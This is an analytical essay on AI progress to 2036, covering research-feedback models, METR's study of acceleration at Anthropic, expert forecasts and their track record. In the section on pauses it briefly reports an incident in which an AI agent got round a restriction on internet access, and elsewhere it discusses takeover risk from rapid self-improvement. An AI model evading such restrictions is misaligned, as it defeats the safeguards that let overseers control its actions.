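Even if the trend slows, the horizon could still grow a great deal by 2036. If it doubles every four months until the end of 2027 and once a year after that, by March 2036 it will have doubled 13.5 times from 16 hours, to about 93 work-years. That is far less than the 8.6 million work-years on the faster path, but still longer than a human career. For tasks like METR's, systems on either path could take on almost any project that one person could finish. The pace of doubling therefore matters less for 2036 than whether the same systems also get better at choosing what to work on, which METR began to test only in its November update.

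## How AI doing AI research could change the pace

AI systems already do some AI research. Extending a trend to 2036 assumes that people will go on doing most of it, at a pace that depends on staff, chips and money. If each generation of AI speeds up the research that produces the next, an effect called research feedback, progress could accelerate just when shortages of money and electricity would otherwise slow it. An intelligence explosion is very rapid growth in capability driven by this feedback. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* notes that in some economic models, many years of progress happen within months once AI agents automate the research.

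### Why AI research suits current systems

A program can check the results of much AI research. Suppose a researcher wants a model to learn the same material with less computation. She changes the training program, trains a small model, and measures how well it predicts text it has not seen. She may have a score within hours. An AI agent can try hundreds of such changes and keep the ones that help.

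A system that was good only at well-specified tasks might find the methods that make its successor good at other tasks. For example, it might find a better method for continual learning. A program could put a model through a month of simulated office work and then test whether the model remembers a promise made to a supplier in the first week. Agents could use this test to compare many ways of storing memories, without anyone reading the transcripts. If that worked, the weaknesses of current models would be a poor guide to AI in 2036.

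Other parts of research need judgment, such as deciding which problem deserves months of computing, whether a result from a small model will hold for a large one, and whether a test measures the right thing. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied did all the engineering on two projects but abandoned ideas too soon. Researchers also need some way to measure a model's work on poorly specified tasks before they can improve it. Faster agents would still have to wait a year for a product's annual sales figures, and an expert can read only so many marketing plans in a day. AI research done by AI may therefore speed up progress most in the skills AI is already best at.

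OpenAI's September 2026 claim to have built an "automated research intern" fits this division of labour. The company defines the intern as a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set the priorities. OpenAI wants an automated AI researcher by March 2028 and has said it is "making strong progress", according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

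### A simple model of research feedback

Let S be software capability, meaning how much a fixed set of chips can do with the best available algorithms. Let R be all the research effort so far. The model assumes that each doubling of R produces r doublings of S, or

S ∝ R^r.

To double S, researchers must multiply R by 2^(1/r). Each doubling of S therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the one before. But if AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, doubling software capability also doubles the amount of research done each month. Each doubling then takes

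2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the last. If r is 1.2, the exponent is −0.17 and each doubling takes 0.89 times as long. If r is 0.7, the exponent is 0.43 and each takes 1.35 times as long. The table supposes that the first doubling takes four months.

| r | First five doublings, in months | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 4.0, 3.6, 3.2, 2.8, 2.5 | 25 months |
| 1 | 4.0, 4.0, 4.0, 4.0, 4.0 | 40 months |
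| 0.7 | 4.0, 5.4, 7.2, 9.8, 13.1 | 18 years |

If r stayed at 1.2, the intervals between doublings would shrink so quickly that any number of doublings would fit into 37 months. But r would have to fall eventually, because there must be some limit to what a fixed set of chips can do. Ten doublings before r fell would still make the software about 1,000 times as capable. With r at 0.7 there is no explosion, but software capability still doubles about eight times in ten years.

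The value of r is hard to estimate because companies have added researchers and chips at the same time, making it difficult to tell which produced the improvements. In July 2026 METR published a note by Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham on a new paper that models whether the feedback could sustain itself.

### Computing and human work as brakes

The simple model leaves out the computing power that experiments need. An agent might write a thousand experiments in an afternoon, but the company can run only as many as its chips allow. Suppose that, with the chips fixed, doubling research labour multiplies useful research by only √2. Each doubling of capability then takes 2^(1/r − 1/2) times as long as the last. With r at 1.2, that is 1.26 times as long, so progress slows. An explosion would then require r above 2.

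Better software partly offsets this constraint, because a more efficient algorithm lets researchers train a test model on fewer chips. It helps less if the important experiments have to be nearly as large as the newest models, since those models keep growing.

The steps that people still do also limit the pace. If AI did 90 per cent of the work instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed, research would go ten times as fast. At 99 per cent, it would go 100 times as fast. Most of the acceleration therefore comes from automating the last few steps, so a modest speed-up over several years would not rule out a sudden one later.

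One of those last steps may be choosing ideas that are likely to work, which AI researchers call research taste. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, thezvi, describes it as a much-discussed limit on automated research. But part of taste can be checked against experimental results. A company has records of thousands of experiments and could train a model on them to predict which new ones will succeed. These records are less useful for deciding what an AI system should be good at.

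### METR's study of Anthropic

The most detailed outside evidence on research feedback comes from METR, which published a study of Anthropic on 5 November 2026. According to Mother Jones, four METR researchers spent 11 weeks on it. They examined benchmark scores for unreleased models, training records and staff surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that they did not ask to try the unreleased models.

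*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes METR's conclusions at length. METR thinks Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Most of the METR team held this view, though some disagreed.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025 the company's scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. But Brinsa points out that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Different assumptions about the difficulty of the benchmark tasks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and METR found that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well.

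The estimate also drops to 1.4 times when METR includes models from other companies, as Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. Anthropic's progress may have been unusually slow before late 2025, and a company that catches up with its rivals can double its pace without the whole field doing so. That would explain why Epoch's index, which covers all companies, was still rising at about its usual rate in September.

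Unreleased models are another possible explanation, because the public index does not include them. Anthropic finished training three such models between July and October. Its earlier estimate, published with the model Haiku 5.5, was 1.7 times. Infobae reports that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer unreleased models. Without those models, one could read the data as a single jump when Claude Mythos Preview arrived, followed by progress at the old rate.

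METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration by October 2026, but that other causes mattered a great deal in late 2025. One Anthropic researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Another said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and now try far more with AI's help. Most of the benefit came from assistance like this, though METR saw signs that AI working alone would soon contribute more.

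Readers can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted so much of the roughly 100-page report METR submitted. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the decision, saying that details of what was driving the speed-up were commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster (statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to know exactly how much AI was helping.

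METR takes no money from AI companies, but it depends on them for access. One co-author received a job offer from Anthropic during the project and declined it. These ties are a reason for caution, although METR did criticise its host. Mowshowitz infers that the hidden evidence makes a stronger case than the public evidence. That may be true, but METR warned that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. The doubling is therefore best treated as the judgment of a small, well-informed team.

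Even if the doubling is exactly right, it does not show that r is above 1, because research speeds up when AI first takes over part of the work, whatever r is. Evidence for a self-sustaining explosion would be improvements that kept arriving faster without more chips or staff. One year of data from a growing company cannot show that.

### Why the measures disagree

In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said the speed-up from AI was large but "not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the central estimate in the private version was just below 2, and Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure might exceed 2. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. In September, Anthropic still found no sustained doubling. Mowshowitz reports that the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 gave a speed-up of at least 1.5 times.

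The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either number, but it matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for dramatic acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considered it plausible that the company's models had already crossed its early warning threshold by 15 July, but agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's view that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration".

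Mother Jones reports that research OpenAI published in November included a measure similar to METR's and found only a small increase in the pace of progress. Yet many OpenAI employees were using tens of thousands of dollars' worth of AI a day. Heavy use of AI therefore does not guarantee a doubling, and part of Anthropic's acceleration may be specific to Anthropic.

Other measures give much larger numbers because they count something other than progress in the models.

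| Measure at Anthropic | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Code merged per engineer, spring 2026 compared with 2024 | 8 times | Amount of code |
| Staff estimates of their own productivity, October 2026 | about 12 times | Individual work |
| Research that Claude "leads", August 2026 | 26% | Share of the work |
| Growth of the capability index since October 2025 | 1.9 times | Scores on well-specified tests |

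Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that the eightfold rise in code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. But METR's Thomas Kwa argued in July that, under standard economic assumptions, the rise still implies that coding agents alone make individual researchers more than twice as productive. That estimate depends heavily on the assumptions. If coding and other work can partly replace each other, one common formula multiplies output by 8^s, where s is the weight of coding in research. A weight of one third doubles output, and a weight of one half multiplies it by 2.8. With equal weights and the elasticity of substitution of 0.25 that Demirer and colleagues estimated for software, the same eightfold rise increases output by only 26 per cent.

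The twelvefold figure is weaker evidence. It comes from informal polls in which employees voted with emoji in the company's chat. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample and the way it framed the questions. Even if employees are right about their own work, the company as a whole speeds up by less. If AI makes half of the work needed for a new model 12 times as fast, but the other half, waiting for training runs and making decisions, takes as long as before, the whole job goes only about 1.8 times as fast.

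Anthropic's index of work led by Claude rose from under 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August. The company used its own models to rate the work, which people still supervised. The index measures Claude's share of the work, not the speed of research. If Claude did its 26 per cent instantly and people did the rest as before, research would go about 1.35 times as fast.

Benjamin Todd extrapolated this index and projected that Claude would lead most of Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of the year. Earlier in 2026, Todd had written in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AI was making researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress much. His extrapolation assumes that the remaining work will be as easy to hand over as the first quarter. Companies presumably automate the clearest tasks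 first, so automation will likely slow near the end.

All the benchmark-based estimates share a limit that matters for 2036. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR thought the acceleration might apply only to tasks that a program or a language model can grade, not to "messy" ones. The study is therefore good evidence that AI helps to improve AI at well-specified work, but little evidence that AI is improving any faster at messier work.

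### How forecasters reacted

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, changed its forecasts the most. In passages that Mowshowitz quotes, its forecasters now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher, which could take over AI research, to arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. Eli Lifland's median for this milestone had previously been about 2030. The forecasters put the chance of a Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which could automate all white-collar work, arriving before 2028 at 35 to 65 per cent.

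METR's study was the largest reason for the change. According to Mowshowitz, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, had given an acceleration like this only about a 4 per cent chance. The project calculated that, if METR is right, AI is speeding up research five months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*. A result he considered so unlikely should change his forecast a good deal if it is real, but less if there is a fair chance that Anthropic was mainly catching up.

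The forecast also depends on how quickly the second milestone follows the first. A system could take over AI research largely by excelling at tasks with measurable results, but to automate all white-collar work it would also have to manage many ongoing tasks at once, including ones whose results are hard to measure. The project gives a substantial chance that both milestones arrive within about a year of each other, which assumes that automated researchers would quickly solve the problems of memory, judgment and feedback that make such work hard. That is possible, but METR's study does not test it.

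Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, concluded from her colleagues' report that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Mother Jones also quotes her view that some of the evidence "naively implies that we would reach extreme superintelligence within a year". She was describing where a simple extrapolation leads, and she called for much more and much better evidence.

Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member who was speaking for himself, saw a "reasonable chance" of a disaster with very large numbers of deaths, or the overthrow of the government, within six months. This is not a prediction that the disaster is likely. Mowshowitz summarises Christiano's position as saying that AI is on course for very rapid progress, with a possible takeover in 6 to 12 months, and that we should pause until safety and security are much better. Mother Jones described the idea of a government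 falling by May as an outlier, even among people who worry about such risks.

Mowshowitz is alarmed but more cautious about dates. He puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 per cent but, without a slowdown, would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He thinks some people are overreacting to the study and should have updated their views months earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already described much the same pace.

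Kokotajlo also discussed the question with the economist Ege Erdil on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast. Kokotajlo reportedly put the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 above 50 per cent, and Erdil put it at about 20 per cent. Erdil's median date for full automation was reportedly 2040, so he thinks full automation will more likely than not come after 2036. The two forecasts are closer than that date suggests, because Erdil still allows for an early explosion. Events in 2027 alone could not prove either man wrong.

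### Reasons for doubt

Ramez Naam, who has criticised the use of METR's time horizons to describe real work, asked in September where the intelligence explosion was. He read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. OpenAI's later figures, which run to October, show clear gains on tasks of two to eight hours, which weakens that part of his case. He also found that agents were gaining reliability more slowly than benchmarks implied. That still matters for how much AI can speed up AI research, because researchers save less time when they have to check everything an agent does.

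The public trend also supports Naam, because a doubling of the pace should eventually show up in released models. People who believe METR's estimate reply that the public sees new models months late. We should know who is right in 2027. If Anthropic's unreleased models are as good as METR's data suggest, outsiders will by then be able to test them or their successors without relying on redacted evidence.

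Another reason for doubt, which Mother Jones points out, is that AI's recent gains came with huge increases in spending and computing power that may not continue. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration, but it did not show that progress would continue if training compute stopped growing. In the simple model, the explosion happens on a fixed set of chips, and no company has tried to improve its models without adding more.

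### What pauses would change

Companies can also deliberately slow research feedback, as some did in 2026. In August OpenAI announced that it had paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. After another incident on 20 September, in which an agent got round a restriction on internet access, OpenAI announced a broader pause on training, testing and tool use by its most capable models. It also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, the *Wall Street Journal* reported.

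A two-week pause hardly affects a forecast for 2036. If capability doubles every four months, it sets progress back by about an eighth of a doubling. A full year's pause would set progress back by three doublings, or perhaps fewer, because chip factories would keep working and developers could use the extra computing power afterwards. In October, after Anthropic's own pause, METR still estimated the company's pace at about twice the old rate.

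The activities a pause covers can matter more than its length. A company that withholds a model from the public can still let its researchers use it to build the next one. A ban on tool use inside the company, which OpenAI's September pause included, directly affects the use of AI to develop better AI, because agents need to run programs to do experiments.

Longer pauses would need agreement between competitors. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Jensen Huang of Nvidia and President Donald Trump disagreed. If the companies slow down in 2027, the AI Futures Project's forecast could fail because its condition was not met, and slow progress that year would provide little evidence about the value of r.

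## What experts and forecasters predict, and how earlier forecasts fared

AI researchers who answer large surveys expect general intelligence much later than the AI Futures Project does, but many of them take seriously the possibility of a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research. In October 2023, the research project AI Impacts asked them about the argument that if AI did nearly all research and development, technological progress could become more than ten times as fast within five years. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports that the median respondent gave this argument about an even chance of being broadly correct.

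### The main forecasts

AI Impacts has surveyed researchers who publish in leading AI conferences and journals four times since 2016. It published the latest survey in September 2026, but the 1,580 respondents had answered in December 2024, before nearly all the AI results that now dominate the debate. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 email addresses and got replies from about 10 per cent. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the venues AI Impacts surveys. If they expect AGI sooner than academics do, as their employers' public statements suggest, a survey of the whole field would give earlier dates.

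The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, people who did unusually well in earlier forecasting contests. In spring 2026 it asked about a demanding kind of AGI, one that outperforms nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives a median date of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. But those dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert thought 80 per cent likely. The experts therefore gave AGI only about half of that, a 40 per cent chance, by 2050. They also answered months before METR's study of Anthropic, which moved some other forecasts by years.

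Metaculus is a website where anyone can enter a forecast and revise it later. In July 2026, its forecasts were August 2028 for "weakly general" AI and October 2032 for the first general AI system. Sarma and colleagues note that forecasters on questions like these once expected AGI in about 50 years, but by 2025 expected it in about five, even when the questions included robotics. Metaculus settles these questions with tests chosen in advance, so a system could pass them and still be bad at work the tests don't cover.

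DeepMind's Shane Legg gives a 50 per cent chance of "minimal" AGI by 2028, meaning a system that can do the intellectual tasks people typically can. That is a much lower bar than beating most professionals. In September 2026 he was still comfortable with that forecast but called it premature to say AGI had arrived, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*.

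Legg's colleague Demis Hassabis has changed his AGI forecast twice in a year. Tom's Guide reports that in December 2025 he thought AGI was five to ten years away, in May 2026 he expected it around 2030, and in October he said 2028 or 2029. He acknowledged using urgent language partly to make governments and economists take the technology seriously, so not every change in his wording reflects new evidence.

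| Forecaster | Asked | What has to happen | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts' respondents | December 2024 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | Even odds by 2042 |
| Expert panel | Spring 2026 | AI outperforms nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if before 2100 |
| Superforecasters | Spring 2026 | Same | 2047, if before 2100 |
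| Metaculus users | July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI passes a set of tests | August 2028 |
| Metaculus users | July 2026 | A general AI system passes a harder set | October 2032 |
| Shane Legg | September 2026 | "Minimal" AGI | 50% by 2028 |
| Demis Hassabis | October 2026 | Human-level AI | 2028 or 2029 |

Legg and the expert panel could both be right, because AI might match an ordinary person many years before it outperforms nine in ten lawyers, engineers and accountants. But experts also disagree when they answer the same question. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes about half the variation in the panel's forecasts to disagreement between experts and about half to each expert's own uncertainty. Most of these forecasts predicted far less progress than the heads of AI companies did.

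### Every task or every occupation

AI Impacts asked some respondents when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others the same about every occupation. It told both groups to ignore anything for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, and to consider what is feasible rather than what businesses adopt. The table gives the year by which respondents thought each milestone had a 50 per cent chance of being reached.

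| Survey | Respondents | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

In 2023, the predicted date for occupations was 69 years later than the date for tasks, and in 2024 it was 56 years later. This is strange because occupations consist of tasks. If machines could do every task involved in running the range of pans, including finding out what the owner wants, they could do the manager's job, so the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks.

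Grace and colleagues do not know why the answers differ so much, but they describe two differences in the questioning. People asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption, while those asked about occupations were not. Only the occupations group first had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then name a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about such a job may well have led them to give later dates.

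Sarma and colleagues describe full automation of labour as requiring economic deployment as well as capability. Under the survey's instructions, capability alone is enough, though some respondents may have overlooked this. The word "task" may also make people think of a well-specified piece of work, while "occupation" reminds them of the judgment and coordination around it. Nobody has tested this explanation, but if it is right, many of the researchers whose forecasts produced the 2042 date were picturing something closer to very strong tools than to general intelligence.

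### How the form of the question changes the date

AI Impacts also asked about dates in two ways. It gave half of the respondents a set of years and asked how likely AI was to reach the milestone by each one. It gave the others a set of probabilities and asked how many years it would take for the milestone to become that likely. In 2023, the first method gave a 50% chance of AI doing every task by 2057, and the second gave the same chance by 2040. This 17-year gap is larger than the 14 years by which the combined estimate from both methods moved between 2016 and 2023.

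Survey forecasts also depend on how analysts process the answers. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that analysts have to fit a smooth curve to each person's few answers and then combine the curves, and that both steps require judgment. Suppose one researcher is sure that AGI will arrive by 2035 and another is sure that it won't arrive before 2100. Their average probability is 50 per cent from 2035 until 2100, so no single date in that period represents their combined view.

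A few very late answers can also make the average forecast decades later. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) report asking 170 people in 2012 and 2013 when there would be a 50% chance of AI that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median answer was 2040 but the mean was 2081, because some people chose years centuries ahead and nobody could choose a year in the past to offset them.

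The first report from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel included forecasts that are easy to mistake for probabilities. The Institute described slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030 and asked panelists what percentage of the panel would choose each description as the best match at the end of that year. A panelist who felt certain that exactly a quarter of the panel would choose "rapid" would answer 25 per cent, despite seeing no chance that most of the panel would choose it. After readers complained, the Institute revised both the report and its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*.

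Its AGI question is whether most panelists will agree that AGI exists, so the answer also depends on future opinion. If experts raise their standards as AI improves, they could agree years after a system appears that most of them would have accepted as AGI in 2026.

### What researchers say about the route

Some surveys ask how AI might reach general intelligence as well as when. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) surveyed 475 people for a 2025 report, and more than three-quarters thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that 60 per cent expected human-like thinking to require methods that are at least half symbolic, which is close to Marcus's view. The 24 researchers on the AAAI's panel listed long-term planning, continual learning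 and memory of past events as weaknesses.

The phrase "current approaches" makes the main result hard to apply to later systems. Training with verifiable rewards was only beginning to spread when the AAAI ran its survey. Respondents might disagree about whether the progress of 2026 came from new methods or from scaling up old ones.

In the most recent survey, which is also one of the smallest, the news site Cybernews questioned 103 researchers online between 1 and 9 October 2026. It defined AGI as a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks unlike those it was trained for. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22.3 per cent thought AGI already existed, 24.3 per cent expected it within two years, and 19.4 per cent expected it in three to five years. Yet 52.4 per cent thought AGI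 would require a fundamental breakthrough, and 19.4 per cent were confident that current methods were enough.

Those percentages correspond to 68 people who thought AGI existed or would arrive within five years, and 54 who thought it needed a breakthrough. The survey had only 103 people, so at least 19 must have held both views. Some people who believe something fundamental is missing therefore don't expect a long wait, perhaps because they think a breakthrough is close.

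Even a random sample of 103 people would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points, and there is no sign that this sample was random. Respondents could qualify with an unreviewed preprint, and only 21.4 per cent came from North America, where many of the leading companies are. The share doubting current methods was over three-quarters in the AAAI survey and 52.4 per cent here, but this is no evidence that researchers have changed their minds, because the questions and the respondents were different.

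### Early polls and the 2016 survey

Some early forecasts of human-level AI have already failed. Müller and Bostrom describe a 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists, in which 17 per cent expected AI at the level of an adult human in 20 years (1992) and 19 per cent in 50 years (2022). At a 2006 conference for the field's fiftieth anniversary, 41 per cent of respondents thought machines would take more than 50 years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41 per cent thought they never would.

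Early forecasters could also be too cautious about specific tests, even those committed to building general intelligence. In 2009 Baum and colleagues asked 21 people at an AGI conference when AI would have a 50 per cent chance of reaching several milestones. The answers were 2030 for passing a school exam for nine-year-olds and 2040 for passing the Turing test. Language models now pass such exams easily, and GPT-4.5 passed a five-minute Turing test in 2025.

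Forecasts from the 2016 AI Impacts survey have a mixed record. Respondents gave even odds that AI would outperform people at translation by 2024, at writing school essays by 2026 and at driving trucks by 2027. Language models could write an essay that would earn a high grade by 2023, but most trucks still have drivers in late 2026.

AI Impacts repeated 18 of the 2016 questions about specific tasks in later surveys, and researchers gave later dates for 15 of them. This shift is a misleading test of whether the 2016 respondents were too optimistic. Respondents estimate how many years from now AI will be able to do a task, and AI Impacts kept every task in the survey whether or not AI had already done it. If people in 2016 expected a task to be feasible by 2020, people answering in 2023 had to give a later date even if AI had done it in 2019.

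### Forecasts that were too low

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) checked his own and other people's forecasts against what had happened over the previous 18 months. He had joined the Forecasting Research Institute's panel in August 2025, so he could compare his answers with those of experts, superforecasters and the public.

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
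|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | Todd: 32% by end of 2026 | 40% by end of 2025; 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score (programming) | Todd: 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue | Superforecasters: $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
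| Share of work tasks done with AI | Most forecasters: 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |

Todd had been more optimistic than most forecasters about both benchmarks. He found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, while AI experts did somewhat better. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* also concludes that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

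Expertise is not always an advantage, though. In a 2022 tournament, 169 people forecast risks from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Domain experts and superforecasters did about equally well overall on the 38 questions that had an answer by mid-2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

Forecasters made their biggest errors about mathematics. In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, the median researcher expected AI to solve a major open problem, comparable to the Millennium Prize Problems, in about 2054. Each of those seven problems carries a $1 million prize, and they include the Riemann hypothesis and the Navier–Stokes question. In 2025 the median expert on the Institute's panel gave a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve one, or help substantially, by 2040. Todd gave a 7 per cent chance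 that AI would solve such a problem by December 2027. Even if mathematicians later reject OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, the survey's median forecast was about 28 years too late, because the computer-checked Riemann proof came in November 2026.

Todd gives two reasons for his mistakes. In early 2025 he did not know whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged how benchmark scores rise. If a model starts with a score of 2 per cent and its odds of getting a question right double every three months, it will score about 7 per cent after six months, 25 per cent after a year, 57 per cent after 18 months and 84 per cent after two years. A forecaster who saw only the first six months and expected another 5 points every half-year would greatly underestimate the later scores.

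He chose which forecasts to review, and he has long argued that AGI might come by 2030, so his conclusion that almost everyone underestimated the pace of AI progress supports his own view. But he also reports results that don't support it. His own forecast of $225 billion in AI revenue by the end of 2026 may prove too high, and he and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now.

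### Forecasts that were too early

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Ten years later, hospitals still train and employ radiologists. Hinton was wrong partly because he treated success at one task as success at the whole job. Reading a scan is a fairly well-defined problem, since doctors can often confirm the diagnosis later. But radiologists also decide which scan a patient needs, compare it with the patient's history and discuss unclear results with other doctors.

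Elon Musk's guess that AI would be smarter than any single person by around the end of 2025 was also wrong. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has a less clear record. In March 2025, AFP's Tom Barfield reported him saying that human-level AI "could come as early as 2026". Like Brooks's NET ("no earlier than") dates, that claim would still be correct if the technology arrived later, but it probably led many people to expect AGI too soon.

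Amodei made more specific predictions at Davos in January 2026, saying that AI would replace the work of all software developers within a year, reach Nobel-level research in several fields within two, and eliminate half of white-collar jobs within five (Fortune, 2026). The prediction about developers looks wrong with a month left in its one-year window. Companies still employ many developers, and even at Anthropic, Claude led only about a quarter of AI research in August. The prediction about research looks better, at least for mathematics.

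Some academics suspect that company leaders have a commercial motive for such predictions. Kristian Kersting of the Technical University of Darmstadt told AFP that businesses had "made these big investments, and they have to pay off", as Fortune (2025) reports. This is a reason to discount the leaders' dates, but Todd found that the leaders were only slightly too optimistic over the previous 18 months. He estimated that developments they expected in six months usually took six to 18 months.

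### Whether the errors form a pattern

AI has mostly managed well-specified tasks sooner than recent forecasts predicted, but forecasts of when it would do whole jobs or reach general intelligence have often been too early. This fits the view that AI progresses fastest where its answers can be checked. Comparing forecasts by the same person also gives the pattern some support. Todd badly underestimated mathematics and programming scores but was about right on the wider economy, and Amodei's claim about research is holding up better than his claim about jobs.

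Part of the pattern arises because a forecast can be shown to be too late only once the event happens. When AI solves a famous problem in 2026, that immediately proves every forecast of 2054 wrong. AGI has not arrived by most definitions, so a forecast of 2025 has already failed, but a forecast of 2050 can't yet be proved too late.

The two kinds of forecast also tend to come from different people. Panels and surveys produced most of the numbers for benchmarks, while the failed claims about jobs and superhuman AI came from famous individuals. Their boldest statements attracted the most attention, and journalists are less likely to remember a cautious prediction about, for example, radiologists.

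There are exceptions. In 1958 the AI pioneers Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new theorem. Both tasks are well specified, but both took decades longer than predicted. Forecasters have also underestimated things other than checkable tasks, including AI revenue and the share of work done with AI.

The record therefore justifies moving survey dates for checkable tasks earlier, at least while recent trends last. Nobody can yet say whether the typical AGI date is too late, so the record doesn't justify moving that date earlier too. A better comparison would have the same panel forecast automatically scored and human-graded benchmarks for the same year. If panelists underestimated results on the human-graded Remote Labor Index by as much as they did on automatically scored benchmarks, whether a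 program can check the work would explain little of their caution.

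## Which results would signal a move towards general intelligence

People who disagree about AI in 2036 can still agree now on which results would change their minds. They need to name those results in advance, because afterwards either side can easily claim to have expected a success or a failure. They must also disagree about how likely each result is, which isn't the case for many famous milestones.

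### How much a milestone should change a forecast

The likelihood ratio of a result is its probability under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other. Suppose a forecaster gives general intelligence by 2036 a 30 per cent chance. The odds are 30 to 70, or about 0.43. When a milestone arrives, Bayes' rule gives

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio.

A ratio of 2 raises the odds to 0.86, which is a probability of 46 per cent. A ratio of 8 raises them to 3.43, or 77 per cent.

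Even the best proof in a century can be weak evidence of a move towards general intelligence if both sides expected something like it. Suppose the chance that AI settles another famous conjecture by 2030 is 95 per cent if general intelligence is coming by 2036 and 85 per cent if it is not. The ratio of those chances is only 1.1, so the proof would raise a forecast of general intelligence by 2036 from 30 to 32 per cent.

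A missed milestone is also evidence. If a milestone has a 40 per cent chance of being reached by 2030 under general intelligence and a 5 per cent chance otherwise, reaching it has a likelihood ratio of 8. Missing it has a ratio of 60/95, or 0.63, which lowers the forecast only from 30 to 21 per cent. A hard milestone is therefore strong evidence if AI reaches it but weak evidence if AI doesn't, and the reverse is true of an easy one.

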